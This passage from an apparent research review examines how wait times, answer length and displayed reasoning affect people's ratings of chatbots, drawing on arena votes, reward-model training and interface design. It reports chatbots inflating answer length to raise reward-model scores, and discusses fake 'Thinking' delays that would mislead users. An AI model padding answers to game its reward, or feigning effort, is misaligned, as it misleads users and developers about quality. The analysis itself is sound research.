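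### When a wait counts for or against an AI

The difficulty of the request seems to matter. Lavnikevich describes a 2025 study by Kim and others (not the group that studied contradictory explanations) in which people saw recordings or screenshots of ChatGPT recommending travel destinations. They preferred a reply after 2 seconds to one after 8 when it listed four destinations, but had no such preference when it listed 30. This fits Efendić and colleagues' finding that slowness hurts most on easy tasks. Even with 30 destinations, however, people did not prefer the slower reply, and difficulty did not significantly change the effect of delay in Lavnikevich's own experiments.

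Whether the task is creation or advice may matter less. Tan and colleagues found no significant difference in how delay affected ratings for the two. But participants doing advice tasks were more likely to suspect a fault in their comments, and few of those who waited 20 seconds said that a good answer made the wait worthwhile.

People also judge a delay against the speed they expect. In conversation, speakers usually leave a gap of 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to research that Lavnikevich reviews. People rate speakers who pause for longer as less knowledgeable and less confident. A virtual receptionist that responds in 6.5 seconds takes more than 20 times as long as a person normally would. Users of a text chatbot have no such rhythm to compare a delay with, and a wait of 9 seconds is normal for a model that reasons before it answers.

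This could explain why delay lowered ratings in Maslych and colleagues' experiment but raised some in Tan and colleagues'. But the experiments differ in other ways. Maslych and colleagues' participants experienced all three delays, so they could compare slow characters with fast ones, while each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one. The shortest waits were similar (1.5 and 2 seconds), which leaves open whether a spoken answer after 9 seconds would ever seem thoughtful.

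Lavnikevich's two studies allow a closer comparison of text and voice because they used the same design. Fast answers had a more general advantage in voice than in text. However, neither study found the predicted effect, and each had different participants, so the difference could be due to chance.

What people see during the wait also matters, but a sign of activity may not be enough. The loading icon made little difference for Maslych and colleagues' characters, while sentences about expertise or empathy improved some impressions of Cox and colleagues' chatbot. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the words "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust. Such words give users a reason for the delay, which could otherwise look like a fault.

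Expectations may change as people get used to reasoning models. Tan and colleagues' participants already used AI assistants at least once a month, but many would have known GPT-4o as a model that starts answering quickly. Someone who regularly waits two minutes for an answer may find a 9-second pause unremarkable and a 2-second answer efficient. The researchers expect that people could become less inclined to see quick answers as shallow.

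### Displayed thinking time

Many chatbots show a label such as "Thought for 40 seconds" above the finished answer. The label can influence people who never waited, such as a manager reading a conversation that a colleague forwarded. No published experiment seems to have varied the time on such a label while keeping the answer the same.

In one similar experiment, Efendić and colleagues gave football forecasts random response times. But there is no obvious reason a forecasting formula would need 12 seconds, whereas a chatbot's answer comes with a label attributing the time to thinking.

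In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants had to identify emotions in photographs of faces. Before each question, a partner announced how long it would need, a random time from 1 to 20 seconds, and participants chose whether to let it answer or answer themselves. Participants never saw the partner's answers, so the experiment measured whether they would hand over a question, not whether they would believe its answers.

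A direct test could use saved conversations, without making anyone wait. Readers would decide whether to accept each of the same right and wrong answers, with a label showing 5 seconds to some readers and 40 seconds to others. A second experiment could vary the real wait and leave out the label, since a person who waits 40 seconds also has time to think or become annoyed.

Such a test would need many more judgments than most of the experiments above collected. Suppose people accept about half of the wrong answers, and the longer time raises that share by δ. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level, the number of judgments of wrong answers needed for each label is roughly

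$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{\delta^2}$$

For a rise of 5 percentage points, this gives about 1,600 judgments per label, or 80 people each judging 20 wrong answers. The number would be higher if some people tend to accept almost everything, because their judgments would then not be independent.

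## Votes and usage logs from public chatbots

On public sites known as arenas, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots side by side and votes for the better one. The sites rank the models by these votes. The sites' records show how people respond to waiting and to length when they ask their own questions. But nobody checks the answers against a key, so the records can't show whether people voted for wrong ones.

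In most logs, slow answers also tend to be longer, to come from stronger models or to deal with harder questions. A cost-saving feature on one arena happened to separate how answers were delivered from their content.

### The same answer, written out or replayed

The French government launched the arena compar:IA in October 2024. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the hiring experiment) studied the site after March 2026, when it began storing recent answers to save money. If a model had recently answered a visitor's opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to replay the model's stored answer or have the model write a new one, which appeared on screen as the model wrote it.

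The developers meant replays to look like fresh answers, so their code released the stored text in about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. A bug shortened the pauses, and the median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer to the same prompts. Visitors therefore saw one answer fill its side of the screen at once, usually while the other model was still writing.

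Chen and colleagues found that voters preferred fresh answers to replays. Of the 474 decisive votes between the two, meaning votes that picked a winner instead of declaring a tie, replays won 22 percent. Their main estimate uses 1,005 decisive votes and compares answers to the same prompt. Being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of roughly 17 to 34. These results run against a suggestion the site's designers made in *compar:IA* (2026), that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

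Many stored texts had first appeared as fresh answers to other visitors, so the researchers could also compare votes on the same text shown both ways. The 265 texts with decisive votes in both forms won 57 percent of those votes when visitors watched the model write them and 29 percent when they appeared at once.

Voters could also attach labels to the answers. The table shows how much more or less often they gave each label to a replay than to a fresh answer, in percentage points:

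| Label | Answers to the same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

People thus called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. They may not have believed the replay contained an error, though. Labels were optional and people chose them when they voted, so someone who already preferred the other answer may have ticked whatever criticism was available.

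Part of the penalty comes from the contrast with an answer that is visibly being written. When both models wrote fresh answers, visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6 percent of them. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay next to a fresh answer, and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay. Someone who uses one chatbot at a time has no second answer to watch, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to everyday use.

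### How far to trust the replay result

The public data mark which answers were replays but not which ones the site could have replayed, so Chen and colleagues identified those from the logs. They found 11,699 eligible answers, of which 65 percent were replays. The chance of a replay seems to have risen from about 0.4 to about 0.75 in early April, and replays were more common for some prompts and models than for others. Comparing all replays with all fresh answers would therefore have been misleading, so the researchers compared answers to the same prompt and accounted for the week.

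Among answers by the same model to the same prompt, the draw looks random. Replays and fresh answers did not differ noticeably in the time of day, the topic or the visitor's experience with the site. Replays were about 1 percent longer and had about 5 percent more reasoning text. If anything, the extra length should have helped them, since voters tend to prefer longer answers. Ninety-three percent of replays matched an earlier answer word for word, and most of the rest probably repeated conversations that the public release leaves out.

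A stored answer can also be out of date, for instance if someone asks for today's date. Excluding time-dependent prompts reduced the penalty only to 24.7 points. The comparison of identical texts has a different weakness, because the replay always came later and was paired with a different rival. Adjusting for the rival model and the length of its answer made almost no difference.

The main limitation is that the site could replay an answer only if several people had typed the same prompt, and many of these prompts were short questions such as what the capital of France is. The most common prompt accounts for 19 percent of the eligible answers, and the ten most common for 62 percent. Schools and universities use the site heavily, so many visitors may have typed a prompt that a teacher gave them. The votes are less concentrated, though. More than half of the decisive votes concerned pairs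 of answers that averaged over 1,500 characters, and the penalty for those was 48.1 points, compared with 19.1 points for answers under 300 characters. So the effect isn't confined to trivia, but nobody knows whether it holds for a hard question that only one person has asked.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. People may give credit for work they can see, as in the labor illusion, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace. The text in this case was a stock answer, and it may also have looked more like one when it appeared all at once. To separate effort from ease of reading, the researchers propose telling half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the penalty for instant text comes from beliefs about effort, it should be smaller among those readers.

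### Slower answers

The same paper has two studies of ordinary delay. The first covers 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, with a median time of 20 seconds for a complete answer. Longer answers take longer to write, so Chen and colleagues measured how slow each answer was for its length:

$$\text{slowness}=\log(\text{time taken})-\log(\text{time expected})$$

The expected time depends on the model, the month, and the length of both the answer and the reasoning. A slowness of 0.7 means the answer took about twice as long as usual for that much text.

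An answer could still be slow because of the question. The researchers therefore also used only the slowness caused by congestion, which they measured by how slowly the same model answered other visitors that day. Congestion slows a model's answers to everyone, whatever they ask. Economists call such a measure an instrument. One check was not fully satisfied, since models wrote somewhat less reasoning text on congested days.

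Voters showed no detectable preference for slower answers in 80,205 decisive votes. When congestion made an answer take twice as long, its chance of winning changed by somewhere between a loss of 5.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.4. By comparison, an answer with twice as much text won about 10 percentage points more often.

Two features of this study limit how well it applies to reasoning models. The site showed neither answer until both models had begun, so a late first word delayed both and couldn't favor either. Speed could affect the vote only through how fast the text appeared after that. Chen and colleagues also removed the time that a model's reasoning normally takes, so they tested whether people give credit for delays caused by a slow server. People might respond differently to a wait they can see is due to reasoning.

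Delay did affect whether people continued. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1 percent of conversations, and doubling the first wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. In the fastest eight tenths, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the differences were under half a point.

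The second study used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. It covers 4,378,514 replies between April 2023 and July 2025, with a median wait of 6 seconds. Users sent another message after 39.2 percent of replies. A wait of 18 seconds instead of 6 lowered that share by 1.3 percentage points in the simple comparison and 1.8 points in the comparison based on congestion. The congestion comparison looks at models that people were using in the same hour, which removes differences between busy and quiet times of day.

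In WildChat, the congestion estimate shows a clear effect for later replies in a conversation but not for first replies, and for GPT-3.5 but not for the GPT-4 models and o1. When the researchers compared replies to the same internet address, the effect grew to 6.7 points. People stop for many reasons, including having what they need, so a shorter conversation isn't evidence that they trusted the answer less.

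Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) seems to contradict the votes on compar:IA. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs an arena inside its own chat application. It found that answers that took longer to load won more often, even after it controlled for the model, answer length and formatting. The company suggests that users may subconsciously take the wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but it warns that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. For example, a model takes longer when it reasons more, and the extra reasoning may have improved the answer. Chen and colleagues' congestion estimate largely avoids this problem, so it is better evidence about the effect of waiting itself.

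Watching a model write seems to win votes, while extra seconds from a slow server do not, and this distinction helps reconcile the laboratory results. Tan and colleagues found that a later first word can make answers seem more thoughtful, but this can't be tested with the compar:IA votes because both answers began together. Buell and Norton's travel site is a closer match to compar:IA, because a running display of the work raised ratings there and extra waiting did not. Participants in the study by Efendić and colleagues trusted slow algorithms less, but they had no text to watch. In a 2025 experiment by Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, described by Chen and colleagues, the speed at which the same text appeared had only a small effect on its rated quality. The effect on compar:IA was much larger, perhaps because visitors had a second answer to compare and had to choose.

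Votes also don't reflect a delay that slows both answers equally. Some visitors won't wait at all. In February 2026, Arena (2026), the company that runs the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, was testing a button that lets visitors switch to faster models before any text appears. If impatient visitors use it, the remaining votes on slow models will come from people who mind waiting less.

### Longer answers in human ratings

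By 2023, researchers had noticed that people comparing two AI answers tend to pick the longer one. Chen and colleagues and Scale AI both cite *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023). Recent work still finds this pattern. According to *JudgeSense* (2026), raters in one collection of comparisons chose the longer response about 70 percent of the time. On Scale AI's arena, an answer won 67 percent of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

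Long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, any of which might attract votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tried to separate these features in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 127,092 French-language compar:IA votes on 116 models. After they accounted for the other features, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3 percent higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52 percent. Bold text had a slightly larger association, at 11.0 percent. The figure for length is small partly because they also accounted for the share of different words in a text, which falls automatically as the text gets longer and so absorbs some of the effect.

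Length mattered far more among short answers than long ones. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the data by length, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6 percent higher odds in the shorter half and 6.3 percent higher odds in the longer half. Maehigashi and Yamada also found that extra text stopped making a difference past a certain length, though that length was much shorter.

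The preference for longer responses also varies with the task. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a response one standard deviation longer wins 60 percent of the time, and 66 percent on prompts that score higher on one of its measures. In *SocialArena* (2026), where people compared role-played dialogue, the longer response won only 51 percent of the time. Those responses were short, and raters had to follow detailed criteria and justify every choice. Any of these conditions could have weakened the preference.

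People may want more detail. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual responses. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey of priorities did not include it. In their written comments, 24 percent of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7 percent asked for a shorter one. Those who asked more often for shorter responses also gave length less weight in other conversations. This suggests that people are at least partly aware of their preferences about length.

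Whether a preference for longer answers misleads people depends on how length relates to quality, and two studies point in opposite directions. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs deliberately generated to differ in quality, and the better one was almost always longer. A rater who always chose the longer output would have picked the better one 99.3 percent of the time. Human raters picked the better one 66.9 percent of the time, so relying more on length would have helped them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined answers about clinical cases and also found that people preferred longer ones. But the models people preferred tended to do worse on the measures most important for safety, so someone who chose a longer answer because it seemed more careful could have chosen a more dangerous one.

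In *JudgmentBench*, researchers also regenerated an output so that the weaker one in the pair was longer, then had raters judge the pairs again. According to the paper, even this can't isolate a length bias, because the added text may contain useful analysis and the regeneration may change the quality in other ways. Goldberg and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by padding peer reviews with material that added nothing.

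### How the preference enters training

Developers use human comparisons to train chatbots, usually with a second model in between. This reward model gives each answer a score *r* and learns to predict which of two answers people will choose. A common formula is

$$P(\text{people prefer } a \text{ to } b)=\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer one about 0.4 higher, since σ(0.4) is about 0.6. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, and it can raise its score by about 0.4 just by writing more.

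In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average response from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens after training with GRPO and a reward model that favored length. Rescaling the reward to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra text in the first run therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

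Corrections of this kind are now routine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, lists three: dividing the reward by the length of the answer, training the reward model to ignore length, and estimating the effect of length afterwards and subtracting it. But in *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models' scores still correlated with length at about 0.27 to 0.37, including those of models trained to have no length bias. For one model, a further correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. A positive correlation isn't necessarily a fault, since the better answers in the test may have been longer.

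AI models that act as judges often favor longer responses too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared several of them with human raters in five languages. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, and Meta's Llama 3.3 by 9.9 points more. Two small models favored them slightly less than people did. Developers who replace human raters with an AI judge may therefore strengthen the push towards long answers.

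### How rankings correct for length

A chatbot that learns to write long answers can rise in a ranking without becoming more accurate. In 2024, two widely used rankings began to correct for this with regression, a statistical method that estimates how several factors each affect an outcome. One was AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Its length-controlled version estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

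The other was Chatbot Arena. Its ranking already used a formula like the one for reward models, with a strength β for each chatbot in place of a score for each answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the difference in length to it:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\,\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}\right)$$

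Fitting the model to the votes gives γ, the effect of length, along with all the strengths. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Li and colleagues added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, and call these adjustments style control.

Suppose two chatbots are equally strong, but A always writes three times as much as B. The length fraction is then (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If γ is 0.8, A wins with probability σ(0.4), or about 60 percent. A ranking with the length term would rate the two equally, but one without it would count A's whole advantage as strength and put A about 70 points ahead, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

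In the 2024 data, length mattered far more than the other style features. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues cautioned that the method can't separate padding from substance. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the correction would then unfairly lower the model's score.

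Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as part of its ranking method, and in 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emoji and emotional tone. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company returned its ranking of AI search engines to the uncorrected formula by default in August 2025, because style had different effects on their answers. In June 2026, Arena added a ranking of AI agents that relies on behavior during real tasks, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to ask again, rather than on votes alone.

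Scale AI's arena corrects its rankings for loading time as well as style. The loading-time correction particularly affects Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which was ranked in two versions, one that reasoned at length and one that did not. The two shared second place in the uncorrected ranking, but correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version to seventh and the other to fourth. This correction makes the ranking more accurate if voters preferred slower answers because of the wait itself, but less accurate if they preferred them because they were better.

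compar:IA applies style control by default. In July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues found that switching it on in the live ranking moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first place and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Expecting GPT-5.3 to be the better model is not independent evidence that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, though it may make the change look like an obvious improvement.

The researchers therefore checked whether correcting the rankings makes them agree better with tests that have right answers. It does not appear to. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Correcting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and correcting for formatting, length and language together lowered it to 0.64. The formatting correction also lowered the correlation with the other six benchmarks that had enough models in common, though each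 of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison with the index covered only 38 models and left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, for which the correction mattered most.

Better models may write longer and better-organized answers, so correcting for style could remove some of what makes them better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side. If a model ranks high on only one, its rank there depends partly on how it presents its answers, and readers can decide how much that matters.

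### Answer length and trace length

Almost all of this evidence concerns the answer, which every voter sees, so it doesn't show how people respond to a long reasoning trace, which voters often don't see. A rater who prefers a 600-word answer to a 200-word one gets more to read and perhaps more useful content, but a 15,000-word trace is mostly intermediate work.

Scale AI's data are more directly relevant to reasoning, because they include votes between Claude models with and without extended reasoning. Voters chose the reasoning versions more often on difficult prompts, but there was little difference on easier ones, which made up most of the questions. This would be expected if voters were responding mainly to the quality of the answer, since extra reasoning adds little on an easy question.

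Researchers do not always separate the length of a model's answer from the length of its reasoning. Chen and colleagues examined compar:IA's source code and found that the site displays the reasoning in a panel above the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues call this text hidden and exclude it from their analysis of wording and formatting, but they measure length with the site's token counts, which may include it. In Chen and colleagues' sample of repeated prompts, the typical answer had about 62 characters of visible text but about 53 output tokens, far too many for that text alone. If the counts include reasoning, part of the reported preference for longer answers reflects reasoning that voters may have skipped.

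The public compar:IA data include both votes and reasoning text, so they could help settle how voters respond to reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues used reasoning length only to adjust their estimates of delay. A researcher could instead compare separately generated answers from the same model to the same prompt to test whether those with longer traces won more often. Many of these prompts have a known answer, so the researcher could also check whether the longer traces led to correct answers.

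## Whether interfaces should hide length, equalise it or explain it

Companies that run chatbots decide how much of a model's reasoning users see. If length misleads people, a company could hide it, make it the same for every answer, or tell users what it means. The right choice depends on whether the person is asking a casual question, reviewing an answer as an expert, or comparing two models.

### How leading chatbots showed reasoning in late 2026

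Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes a timer in the Claude app that shows how long Claude has been thinking, and an expandable section above the reply that contains a summary of the reasoning. Users see the time automatically but have to expand the section to read the summary. The summary sometimes breaks off, with a message that the rest isn't available, because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged something in the reasoning.

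Claude's users also choose an effort level, from low to max. Anthropic tells them that higher effort means "more thorough responses" and recommends max for the most difficult work, where correctness is critical. Users can't turn thinking off on its newest models, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

ChatGPT has a slider for reasoning effort, with positions labelled Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Cheaper plans have fewer positions, and free users get a button labelled Think. OpenAI introduced the slider and the button in August 2026 in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, which said higher effort should feel like the model is "taking extra time for a more comprehensive answer". A pop-up in the free version had the heading "Get smarter answers". OpenAI is more cautious with developers. Its guide *Reasoning models*, from the GPT-5.5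 period, advises them to use extra-high effort only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

ChatGPT's display is also becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI says that GPT-6 may begin an answer while it is still thinking and add more detail later, so the first words no longer mark the end of the reasoning. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT always showed some reasoning if the user had selected Thinking manually. OpenAI warned that if ChatGPT had switched to Thinking by itself, it might not show a brief trace, so a user who saw no reasoning couldn't conclude that there had been none.

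Android Authority's *Gemini app's latest UI change* (2026) reports that Google simplified the Gemini app's menu in July 2026, and that it now shows a single option called "Extended thinking". In the older menu, Google recommended that option for complex problems and "Standard" for most questions, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app simplifies thinking level picker, rolling out settings for ‘Notifications’*. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* tells users that the Pro model generally takes longer than the others, and that they should double-check responses from all of them.

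These help pages say when to ask for more thinking, and more thinking does tend to improve answers. They don't mention that, for many models, unusually long thinking on one question is a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong. Someone who has learned from the slider that more thinking gives better answers could easily conclude that a long time on the timer also means a better answer.

### The case for hiding the reasoning

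The best argument for hiding the reasoning is that people can't be swayed by text they don't see. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident but no more discerning. In a study by Chen and colleagues, visible reasoning made hiring managers more likely to follow an AI that had less knowledge than they did.

Hiding the text doesn't hide the wait, however. A user who watches a spinner for 90 seconds still knows the answer took a long time. Buell and Norton's travel site study suggests that people also value a service less if they have nothing to watch while they wait. A company could show a sign of activity that doesn't depend on how long the model has been working, but any display of work may make the product seem better than it is.

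Hiding the trace also removes evidence. In Palod and colleagues' study, full traces seem to have helped people a little to recognize right answers. A mathematician or programmer who can check individual steps might benefit more. Even the length could help a reviewer who knew that a certain model's longest traces were usually failures.

Anthropic says that showing summaries instead of full reasoning traces keeps the benefits of thinking while preventing misuse, and some of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning as part of the answer. But customers still pay for the hidden text. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens billed (86 percent) are reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. Google also charges for the full reasoning when it returns only a summary, and an example in its *Gemini thinking* has 297 thinking tokens and 171 answer tokens.

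Both companies report the number of reasoning tokens, but customers can't count hidden tokens themselves. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning charges should be verifiable. This would solve only part of the problem they describe, because effort is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't tell how much of it they needed even after buying it. A customer with an accurate bill would know that the model wrote 1,024 tokens of reasoning, but not whether the question needed that many.

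### Keeping hidden traces for auditors

A company can hide a trace from users without destroying it. Anthropic sends developers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each thinking block. The developer can't read it, but sends it back with the next message so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI and Google use encrypted reasoning for the same purpose.

These copies are for continuing a conversation, not for audits, but they show that a trace can be both stored and kept private. An auditor with permission to decrypt a random sample could count the tokens and compare them with the bills. The auditor could also test whether answers with long traces are more often wrong, which customers can do only roughly, and check whether the summaries leave out important dead ends. For this to work, the auditor would have to choose the sample, and the company would have to keep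 the traces long enough for problems to emerge.

An organization that uses a model with open traces, such as DeepSeek's, can decide for itself who sees them. A hospital could show its doctors only the answer and the supporting sources, store every trace, and give the traces to a review team when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong. The doctors would avoid the traces' persuasive effect, and the hospital would still have them as evidence. The hospital would also have to protect the traces, because they may repeat everything the doctor typed about the patient.

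### The case for equalising

Equalising means presenting answers so that they don't differ in length or speed. It is most useful when someone compares two models without knowing which is which. On the French arena compar:IA, stored answers lost votes because they appeared all at once while the other model's answer was still appearing. The site could have prevented this by waiting until both answers were complete and then showing them together.

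This leaves the text of both answers unchanged, so unlike Scale AI's correction for loading time, it can't remove a real difference in quality along with the effect of the wait.

Equalising speed makes everyone wait for the slower model. If one answer takes 8 seconds and the other takes two minutes, the voter sees nothing for two minutes, and impatient visitors will leave. People also care about speed itself. Tan and colleagues review earlier work which found that people searching the web prefer to click on the faster page even if the content is identical. A ranking that equalises speed should therefore publish each model's speed separately, so that readers can decide how much a faster answer is worth to them.

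Outside arenas, a company could equalise the visible reasoning, for example by attaching a 60-word summary to every answer. People could then no longer prefer an answer because it came with more text, but they would also lose any information they could have got from the length. Suppose one trace has 300 tokens and another has 30,000, in which the model tried six approaches and abandoned five. If both become smooth 60-word summaries, the reader can't tell that the model had trouble with the second question. A better summary of the same size would mention the five abandoned approaches, since these seem to predict errors better than length does.

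Summaries of equal length would still persuade people, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the hiring experiment, one short reason was enough to produce most of the effect.

### Whether an added delay deceives users

To equalise speed, software has to delay finished answers. Tan and colleagues call response time a "tunable design variable with ethical implications". Their results support this, because people rated answers as more thoughtful when they added longer delays. The researchers also describe a study by Lee and colleagues in which people using image generators thought that slower rendering meant the AI was "thinking harder", and some rated the results more highly even though the content was identical.

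A company could exploit this to make its product look better without improving it. If it put the word "Thinking" over an answer that was already finished, it would be telling users something false. Adding a silent delay because users will mistake it for thought can also reasonably be called deception, since the benefit depends on their mistake even though the delay makes no statement.

Some added delays work differently. Text that appears at reading speed may be easier to follow than text that appears all at once. Steady timing may also help, since other research in Tan and colleagues' review suggests people lose confidence when a familiar system suddenly responds much faster or slower than usual.

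A useful test of a delay is whether its benefit would remain if users knew about it. If users were told that an answer had been ready for seven seconds, they would still find evenly paced text easier to follow, but they would have no reason to think the answer more thoughtful. The delay in an arena passes this test, because the comparison works just as well when visitors know that both answers will appear together once both are ready.

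### The case for explaining, with an example

Explaining means telling users what this much reasoning implies for this model on this kind of task. In an invented example, a company marks 1,000 of its model's answers to tax questions and finds that 80 percent are correct. It chooses a trace length that only 5 percent of the correct answers exceed, but 30 percent of the wrong ones do:

| Trace length | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
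|---|---|---|---|
| Past the threshold | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Below the threshold | 760 | 140 | 84.4% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the overall accuracy with the two percentages:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{past the threshold})=\frac{0.80\times 0.05}{0.80\times 0.05+0.20\times 0.30}=\frac{0.04}{0.10}=0.40$$

The interface could then display: "The model reasoned for unusually long about this question. On tax questions, answers like this have been right about 4 times in 10." Users who had taken the long wait as a good sign would learn that it suggests a less reliable answer. For every 100 answers they set aside because of this warning, they would avoid about 60 wrong ones and lose about 40 right ones.

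An answer without the warning is only slightly more likely to be correct than the average answer (84 percent instead of 80), and 140 of the 200 wrong answers fall below the threshold and get no warning. If users treat a missing warning as a sign that something has checked the answer, they may become less careful with most of the model's errors. The company could reduce this risk by giving the figure for every answer, not just the long ones.

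Apparently nobody has published a test of such a message on users. They might ignore it or keep trusting long reasoning because it looks careful. The message also makes sense only if the company has measured the threshold on answers like the one the user sees.

### Why each model and task needs its own threshold

The 40 percent in the example depends on three numbers, and each of them can change. The table shows some invented variations:

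| Situation | All answers correct | Correct answers past the threshold | Wrong answers past the threshold | Correct, if past | Correct, if below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 5% | 30% | 40% | 84% |
| Easier questions | 95% | 5% | 30% | 76% | 96% |
| Harder questions | 50% | 5% | 30% | 14% | 58% |
| Higher effort setting | 85% | 25% | 60% | 70% | 91% |
| A model whose long traces are no worse | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

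On the easier questions, people relying on the original message would expect 4 right answers in 10, when the true figure is almost 8. At the higher effort setting, the model writes longer traces for all questions, so far more correct answers exceed the old threshold. The last row is plausible because Qwen3's longest traces were not its least accurate.

Trace length also changes within a single product. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer, so a threshold based on opening questions would probably flag too few answers later in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, token counts can vary a lot even for the same prompt, so an answer just past the threshold might have fallen below it on another attempt. A message based on ranges of length would avoid treating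 5,100 tokens as alarming and 4,900 as fine.

The model may change without the user choosing a new one. ChatGPT's menu has a "Latest" option, which OpenAI moved to GPT-6.2 as that model became available. Users who reach their thinking limit may also continue with another model. A warning that doesn't account for these changes could be out of date within a day.

These measurements require many marked answers. In the original example, only 100 of the 1,000 answers pass the threshold, so with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 50 percent. A company with three kinds of task and four effort settings would need 12,000 marked answers for that level of precision, and a new set for each new model. This is realistic for a firm that asks one model the same kind of question thousands of times, but much harder for a general chatbot, because it is often unclear whether a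 new question resembles those in the marked set.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Instead of explaining the length, a chatbot could state how reliable the answer is. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how well this might work. They reused the ratings from their experiment with three levels of stated certainty, and they knew the model's internal confidence in each answer, which they had calculated from the probabilities it gave to its tokens. They then set two cut-offs, *a* and *b*, and chose the wording by a simple rule:

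$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if confidence}\le a\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } a<\text{confidence}\le b\\ \text{sure} & \text{if confidence}>b\end{cases}$$

They kept only the ratings from readers who had seen the wording that matched the model's confidence. If the model had a confidence of 0.3 in an answer, for instance, they might keep the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure" and drop the others. This simulated matched wording using existing data from people who had seen all three kinds at random.

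For all three models, readers were better calibrated than with the default explanations, though generally still less well calibrated than the models themselves. Discrimination also improved, with very strong evidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (Bayes factors above 100) and moderate evidence for PaLM2 (6.48). Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs partly by using the same data, which could make the improvements look larger than they are, but they report that other cut-offs gave similar results.

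Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer is likely wrong doesn't tell anyone which of the other three is right, and most of these readers knew little about the subjects. In everyday life, a person who reads "I am not sure" can look the matter up, ask someone or decide later. Readers in the experiment could do none of these, so the results may understate the value of the wording.

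The simulation can't show how people would respond if they saw matched wording every day. They might learn to rely on it more, because it would be right more often than the random wording in the experiment, but this would also expose them more to its mistakes. Both models in the multiple-choice experiments tended to be overconfident, and a chatbot that says "I am sure" about a wrong answer could be more misleading than one that gives no indication of its confidence.

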